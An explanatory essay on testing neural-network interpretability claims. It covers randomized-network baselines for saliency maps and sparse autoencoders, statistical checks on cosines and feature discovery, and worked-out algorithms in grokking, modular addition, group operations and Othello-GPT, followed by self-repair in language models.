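The idea of testing a method on a randomized network is older than this. A saliency map shades an image according to how much each pixel matters to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the classifier's score for a class, so a pixel stands out if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Researchers devised many refinements, often guided by how convincing the pictures looked.

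In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when no learned weights remained. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network has not learned to recognize a handwritten 0, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

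For some other methods, the result depended on the measure of similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomized many layers, and the magnitudes of the pixel scores still matched the original map well. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, stopped matching almost immediately.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. If a picture contains a single object, a map that traces it will look right for almost any network, so the test can't distinguish a good method from an edge detector. A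 failed comparison with a null network is therefore subject to Duhem's problem, like any other failed prediction, because the fault may lie in the test.

### Any algorithm in any network

Unlike saliency maps and probes, some methods intervene on the network. One of the most ambitious of these methods tests for causal abstraction, which means that the network implements a particular algorithm. Take the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One algorithm for this task first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks a name accordingly. To test whether a language model does the same, a researcher looks for the part of its activations that stores the order and replaces it with the corresponding part from another text. She then checks whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give if its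 stored order were replaced in the same way. The share of replacements for which the answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The order need not be stored in particular neurons, so the researcher first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which should hold the order. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would compute, and set new activations that make the network give the required answer, so the network only has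 to supply the input.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also tested networks that can't. With a flexible map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy, even though they can't continue the text about the mango. A small random network reached over 80 per cent on a task with two possible answers. With a linear map, a 410-million-parameter model came close to 100 per cent only once it was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

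A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore unsurprising in any network, but a high score with a linear map is at least informative. Using only linear maps assumes that models store causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption. It reports that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have done so. But most searches have used linear maps, which may partly explain why nobody has found one.

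*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of superfluous parts. The paper applies the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into models by hand gave the expected results, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

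### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

People judge sparse autoencoders largely by whether their features make sense, which risks the same problem as judging saliency maps by eye. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. One version had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another had all but the embeddings replaced, and a third used the model's weights from before training. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. They then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activate the feature.

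In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. A control gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so "dog" had a different vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear gap. But if high scores are about as common on random networks as on trained ones, a high score has a Bayes factor close to 1 and provides almost no evidence about whether the network learned the feature.

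The features themselves were different, however. One feature from a fully randomized model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. To measure how far features go beyond single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

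where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation on the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the randomized models it generally stayed lower. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

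Other measurements also separate trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia model of a billion parameters with a random one. The trained model scored much higher on most tests that use labelled data, but only slightly higher on automatic descriptions. It scored lower on one test, probably because probes on the random model were already poor, which makes that comparison hard to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how features affect a model's output, using the random directions of an untrained autoencoder as a baseline. These directions had no interpretable effects, even in late layers. Researchers therefore have better measurements than the description score for showing that a feature does more than reflect the input.

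Researchers can also randomize the interpretability tool instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan. The team notes that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

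The strongest baseline was not very random, which makes these results less damaging than they look. Its dictionary directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. When the team froze the encoder or the decoder completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.63, and the autoencoders accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in the activations instead of 85 per cent.

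### How large a cosine is surprising

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, but everyday intuition about the values in between fails in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a researcher compares a probe's direction with an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and finds a cosine of 0.1. This looks negligible. For two random directions in d dimensions, though, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of

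1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.0156

Her cosine is 6.4 standard deviations from the value expected by chance. Fewer than one in five billion pairs of random directions would be this closely aligned, whether they pointed the same way or opposite ways.

She may have found the entry by searching a dictionary of 30,000 for the best match. In that case she should compare it with the best of 30,000 random directions, whose cosine is roughly

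√(2 ln n / d) = √(2 × 10.3 / 4096) ≈ 0.07

Her cosine of 0.1 is still well above this. Fewer than one in 200,000 random dictionaries would contain a match that close. But a cosine of 0.06 would be unremarkable as the best of 30,000, even though it is nearly four standard deviations above the mean for a single random pair.

Both calculations assume that all directions are equally likely, but real activations are not spread so evenly. If they vary mostly along a few directions, they may behave as though the space had only 100 dimensions. The standard deviation of the cosine between two such activations is then 1/√100, or 0.1, and her finding is ordinary. A component that all the vectors share has a similar effect. If it accounts for a tenth of each vector's squared length, the average cosine between them is 0.1. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of the smallest Pythia models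 become very uneven late in training. The researcher should therefore draw her random directions from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Korznikov and colleagues tried both random directions that matched the covariance and evenly spread ones.

By the same arithmetic, a vector in their strongest baseline can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between evenly spread directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, and 0.6 is about 29 times that. Each entry could therefore move a long way towards a learned feature and still count as close to random. The baseline is good evidence that the usual scores don't require fully trained directions, but weaker evidence that they require no learned directions at all.

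### Testing thousands of features at once

Testing many features creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. If a researcher tests 32,000 features for a link with sentiment and accepts any with p below 0.05, she should expect about 1,600 false discoveries even if none of them has such a link. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent. Here the threshold would be 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016, and a test would need at least about 640,000 null networks to produce a p that low. It takes much less computation to repeat the entire search on each null network, record the best score among all its features, and compare the real network's best score with those. Twenty null networks are then enough to get p below 0.05, because there is only one comparison.

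Researchers who want a list of features rather than a single winner can limit the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false discoveries among the features they report. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is a fake version of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, but the procedure generates it without looking at the labels. Enkhbayar trained one classifier to predict sentiment from the features and the knockoffs together, and subtracted the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its original's:

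Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is then an estimate of how many useless features have reached +t by luck. To keep the false discovery rate below q, the procedure chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

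Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a q of 0.1. The procedure kept 129 features, with t at 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1.

The method doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters of the features carry no signal, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. A feature that largely duplicates another can easily fail to qualify. The limit on false discoveries is also guaranteed only if the knockoffs have the same distribution as the original features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but many autoencoder features are exactly zero on most inputs.

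Knockoffs might not have ruled out the findings in the random BERT either. Its activations preserve the words of a review, so they are related to sentiment, and a method designed to find real associations may well keep some of them. Correcting for multiple tests removes associations that arise by chance in the sample, but a null network is needed to show that a real association does not come from training.

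### What a random network still contains

The analogy with the salmon is imperfect for the same reason. A dead fish doesn't respond to photographs, but a random network responds to everything in its input and passes much of the structure on. Heap and colleagues show this for a single layer without its nonlinear step. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features z, with directions given by a matrix D, plus some noise. Multiplying by random weights W gives

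Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

which has the same form, with the same few features active and only their directions changed. An autoencoder can therefore look for them after the layer as well as before it. In simulations with nonlinear networks, random layers seemed to preserve this kind of structure and sometimes to strengthen it, though the team leaves open which effect matters more in random transformers.

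The "Stark" feature may thus accurately reflect what a random network represents, even if its description does not. By the same reasoning, a trained network that does no better than random ones may still contain the information being probed for. Méloux and colleagues make this point about parts of speech. Much of what a probe needs to identify them is already in the token embeddings, so the comparison measures only what the trained network adds.

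A result that is stronger in a trained network than in random ones shows that training made a difference, but it may not be the difference the researcher has in mind. For instance, training also changes the sizes of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measurements, randomized models with weights of the trained size resembled the trained model more than its own untrained version did. A researcher who compared the trained model only with its untrained version could mistake an effect of weight size for a learned feature.

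Different null networks, and other kinds of randomization, answer different questions:

| What the researcher randomizes | What she keeps | What a clear difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Training mattered somewhere |
| The layers only | Also the learned embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers | The rest of the network | The finding depends on that block |
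| The orientation of the activation space | All distances and angles | Individual neurons matter, beyond the space as a whole |
| The labels | Network and inputs | The activations are related to the labels |

She can also use a checkpoint from partway through training, which shows whether the finding appeared early or late.

The researcher who found 137 neurons with two subjects among 999 could start with the first row. If 20 networks with random weights have between 120 and 150 such neurons each, her count is about what the architecture and the photographs produce by themselves, and she has no reason to revise a theory of what networks learn. If they have between 10 and 30 each, training must have contributed to her count. She could also rotate the activation space to test whether her neurons differ from arbitrary directions.

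Choosing a null network means choosing a reference class, as with the gates in ARC's circuit, but here researchers can try several and report them all. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which null networks they used. They note that several require no more than one extra pass through the network, and they exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. However, comparison with a null network can't distinguish between explanations that outperform it equally well, and even small networks can have a great many such explanations.

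## Small networks whose algorithms can be worked out in full

A researcher choosing between explanations that all do better than a null network needs to know what the network computes, and in a very small network she can sometimes find out. A network that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so she can test them all, and she can use the mathematics of the task to decide which algorithms to look for. If something in such a network surprises her, she has a fair chance of learning exactly where her expectation was wrong.

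### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as clock hours do after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. The team trained it on half the equations and tested it on the rest.

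Within 1,000 steps, the network got almost all the training equations right but did no better than chance on the others. Most people would have stopped there, concluding that it had memorized the training data. The team kept training, and after about 100,000 steps the network began to get unseen equations right. After nearly a million, it got almost all of them right. The team called this late generalization grokking.

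The delay before the network generalized was longest when data was scarce. For one table, when the network was trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training. For some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the entries.

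Grokking isn't peculiar to neural networks trained on mathematical tables, though it first looked that way. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, so a theory that relies on a special property of neural networks can't be the whole explanation.

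### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a transformer with a single layer, trained on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 113, and it generalized after about 10,000 passes through its training data. The network turns each number into an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 360°/113, and combines two numbers with the identities

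cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

An ordinary clock has 12 numbers, 30° apart. To add 8 and 6, the algorithm starts with the cosine and sine of their angles, which are −0.5 and −0.866 for 8 (at 240°) and −1 and 0 for 6 (at 180°). The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866, which correspond to 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 0.5² + 0.866² = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

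With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, on which successive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, and adds the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of five cosine terms accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each sum. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 per cent, which would be odd if the network depended on anything the account leaves out.

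Because the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. To see how well the rotations work by themselves, they measured the *restricted loss*, which is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. To see how well the network could do by memory, they measured the *excluded loss*, which is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the scores.

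| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network thus spent about 8,000 training passes building its algorithm without getting better at unseen sums. Its performance then improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering.

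Grokking was surprising in two ways. Researchers can explain the sudden improvement in test scores without changing their view of training, because the suddenness came from the measurement. The mechanism developed gradually, as one would expect when training consists of many small corrections. But researchers have to revise the rule of thumb that a network with perfect training scores and very poor test scores has stopped learning anything useful.

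The explanation has limits. Nobody could have used the restricted loss to forecast the improvement, because it depends on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. They say they can't predict when such a change will happen. Their networks also didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, but Power and colleagues' million-step example had no weight decay. Something else must have favoured the general solution there, perhaps the noise from training on small random batches.

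### The clock and the pizza

The rotation algorithm is a natural solution, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in architecture can lead a network to learn a different one. The rotation algorithm has since turned up in a very different kind of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures and uses the same identities.

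Researchers trained two single-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that it always treated both numbers alike. Both networks learned to add perfectly, and both arranged the numbers in circles. The network with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which the researchers call the clock. This algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible.

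The network with fixed attention averaged the two points instead, giving their midpoint. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 is directly opposite, at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. These lines divide the circle into slices, so the team calls this algorithm the pizza.

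The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sum of 10 and 4 is 2 and the sum of 11 and 5 is 4, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. The formulas for the scores show the difference:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is 0.866 for 8 and 6 but 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other on the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs opposite each other. When the team left it with one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

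A researcher who knew only the clock could easily have missed this, because the network added perfectly and contained the circles she expected. When the team isolated one circle at a time, the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance in the scores, and she might have put the rest down to noise. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent. The decisive test was whether the score of the right answer depended on the difference between a and b, as it does only under the pizza formula. In the network with fixed attention, it clearly did.

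The team then varied the strength of attention in many networks and found a sharp boundary between clocks and pizzas. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a clock. The claim that networks learn to add by rotation therefore had to be revised to specify when they should do so. The revised claim is still incomplete, because most of the networks were neither clocks nor pizzas. By the team's strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the single-layer networks that added perfectly had circular representations, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve, and the team left these for later work. Many of the networks had weakened attention, however, so the percentages may differ for ordinary transformers.

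Zhong and colleagues were also surprised that, with only one circle left, the clock network's scores for right answers varied with a + b, though under the formula they shouldn't. They suggest that the network's last step is slightly inaccurate. An error there would affect all pairs with the same sum in the same way, which fits the pattern, but the explanation remains a conjecture.

### Two explanations of the same shuffles

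Addition modulo 113 is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. One shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some third shuffle, and in *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the third shuffle from the first two.

They proposed that the network uses a generalization of the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a) so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

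A group has several basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations. Two of them accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Ablating the more important one raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. The team found different selections of representations in 50 networks trained from different starting weights, and concluded that networks share a general algorithm but not its details. They were puzzled that the networks much preferred one representation with 4 × 4 matrices to another of the same size.

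Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and disagreed. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of multiplying +1 and −1. In their account, a typical neuron checks where one card ends up, for example whether two shuffles in a row move card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves the card in some place to place 5. Card 1 reaches place 5 if those two places are the same. To compare them, the neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one shuffle, and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other, so the two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and place, identify the combined shuffle. The sets of shuffles that a neuron treats alike are called cosets.

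The team trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and more than 99 per cent of the neurons followed this pattern at least to some extent. A neuron normally turns negative sums into zero, so it can't distinguish them from an exact match. The team's account therefore led to the strange prediction that taking the absolute value instead should make the check more reliable, even though the networks were never trained that way. The networks' loss did fall after this change, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

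Much of the other evidence didn't distinguish between the two accounts. For the representation that the networks preferred, the trace is the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. A network that counted matching cards would produce the same scores as one that multiplied matrices, so researchers should have expected a good fit to those scores on either account.

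*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had missed how they fit together. The preferred matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron handles one pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. This also explains why the other representation is less common, since it needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

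They tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. If the explanation is good, the program can guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and took about a third as long as trying every pair. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

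That zero doesn't refute the coset account, because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything an explanation leaves open. But the team also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and the results still seemed to support the account. By Mayo's severity requirement, those interventions had been weak evidence, since the account could pass them even where it was false.

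Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite the dispute as a reason to audit interpretability claims. Neither of the earlier accounts described the algorithm completely, though both teams' observations about single neurons still stand. Wu and colleagues' new account is also incomplete. They claim to understand only about half of their networks, and in many of the others they found definite departures from the explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors.

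### Counting every explanation

In the dispute over shuffles, researchers compared the explanations that people had happened to think of. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

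They first looked for circuits by testing every part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations. There were 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, the team looked for places in the network that might carry out its steps, and tested them with interchange interventions like those in the mango example. They found 159 ways of matching steps to places that got a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

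Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect arrangements from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the team had to skip the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect arrangement. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the options to one either.

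Some of this variety comes from treating activations as either 0 or 1. In one network, the same neuron computes "not both" if the dividing line is at −0.003, and "neither" if it is at 0.321. The neuron's activation evidently falls as more inputs are true, and describing it that way would cover both readings. They conflict only because the method makes the researcher choose between them. The 85 circuits are harder to reconcile because they differ in which neurons and connections they include.

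All 45,543 interpretations fit perfectly, so a researcher who finds one of them should not be impressed by its fit. If she considered them all equally likely, she would need another 15.5 bits of evidence to single one out, or almost 20 in the typical network with five neurons per layer. She should be impressed by an explanation that passes a test most of its rivals fail, as the pizza formula did.

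After this finding, researchers can no longer assume that an explanation is the right one just because it reproduces the behaviour and passes the interventions. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists use two formulations of mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. Someone who wants to know what the network would do on unfamiliar inputs has more reason to care, because explanations that agree on every input tried so far may disagree on new ones.

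### How far this carries to large models

None of these teams could have studied a large language model in the same way. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, which is too many to try. The researchers also knew from trigonometry and group theory which structures to look for, and no comparable theory exists for writing a polite letter. Even with these advantages, analyzing one small network took a lot of manual work, and two careful teams came to different conclusions about another.

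The algorithms found in small networks may not appear in larger ones. A one-layer transformer that adds by rotation is at best a hint about how a chatbot adds, especially since the choice between the clock and pizza algorithms depended on the strength of attention. The warnings about methods are more likely to apply to larger networks. If a method can't single out the right explanation in a network with six hidden neurons, anyone who relies on it in a larger one should have a reason to think it works better there.

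Large models might have fewer valid explanations because they have to do many things at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But the number also rose steeply with the size of the network, and nobody knows which effect is stronger in large models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the team examined only the last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and still found 3,209 circuits that worked.

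## Interventions on larger models that gave unexpected results

Researchers can't list every candidate explanation of a model with millions or billions of parameters, so they usually test one at a time by changing something inside the model and watching its output. Between 2022 and 2024, four lines of such work gave results that clashed with common beliefs about networks or the tools for studying them, and only some of those beliefs survived.

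### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as A4 or H6. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet 99.99 per cent of the network's predicted moves were legal. A version trained without any games that opened on square C5 predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time, so memorization alone doesn't explain the result.

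The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. If features are directions, a linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, should be enough. But linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer. On a network with random weights they misclassified about 27 to 29 per cent, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network.

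Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. The representation also affected the output. When they adjusted the activations until a non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept using linear probes but changed the labels for the squares. Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white alternately, and the rules are the same for both, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 90.9 to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the layer.

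The labels make such a difference because of a multiplication. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its success didn't show that the network had stored the colours.

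Judging by the original error rates, the linear probes on the trained network were probably finding the empty squares but failing almost completely on colour. That is a much more specific failure than "the board isn't linear". A probe that always guessed "empty" was wrong 47 per cent of the time, so about 47 per cent of squares held a disc. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong on about half of the occupied squares, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes did only slightly better, with error rates of 20.4 to 23.1 per cent.

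The linear hypothesis implied that some set of labels would work, but not which one, and a researcher who can try any labels has a good chance of finding some that fit. Nanda and colleagues write that the hypothesis has "real predictive power", but in the same paper that reports the result. The better evidence is that the new labels led to further successes, as Lakatos asked of an adjustment to a theory. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations should change an opponent's disc into the player's own in the network's representation of the board. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

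One comparison in the paper is weak. Its probes on a random network classified only 34 to 37 per cent of squares correctly, which is worse than always guessing "empty". Probes on Li and colleagues' random networks reached 71 to 73 per cent, a more demanding baseline, though for the old labels. An accuracy of 99 per cent is still far above that.

The new account also didn't explain why, from about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. That shouldn't happen if it always works out the board first. However, editing the board still changed its moves in late positions. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has additional shortcuts for nearly full boards.

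Later researchers have built on the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same kind of linear representation even in a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on a test that didn't rely on labelled boards. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) starts from the linear board representation and looks for the neurons that use it.

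### Heads that take over from other heads

Given the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the language model GPT-2 small can supply "Juana", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a few "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Removing the name movers should have stopped the model from copying the name, but other heads that don't normally copy it, which the paper calls backup name movers, began to do so.

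The team guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks with backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. That model also compensated for ablations, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The experiment compared each component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the logit of the predicted token, the score that the model later converts into a probability. The total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher ablates the component. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also removes input that later layers use. But on 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect was usually smaller in most layers.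 After the ablation of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the favoured answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together offset about 70 per cent of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They defined

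self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and very uneven. On some tokens, ablating the head even improved the prediction.

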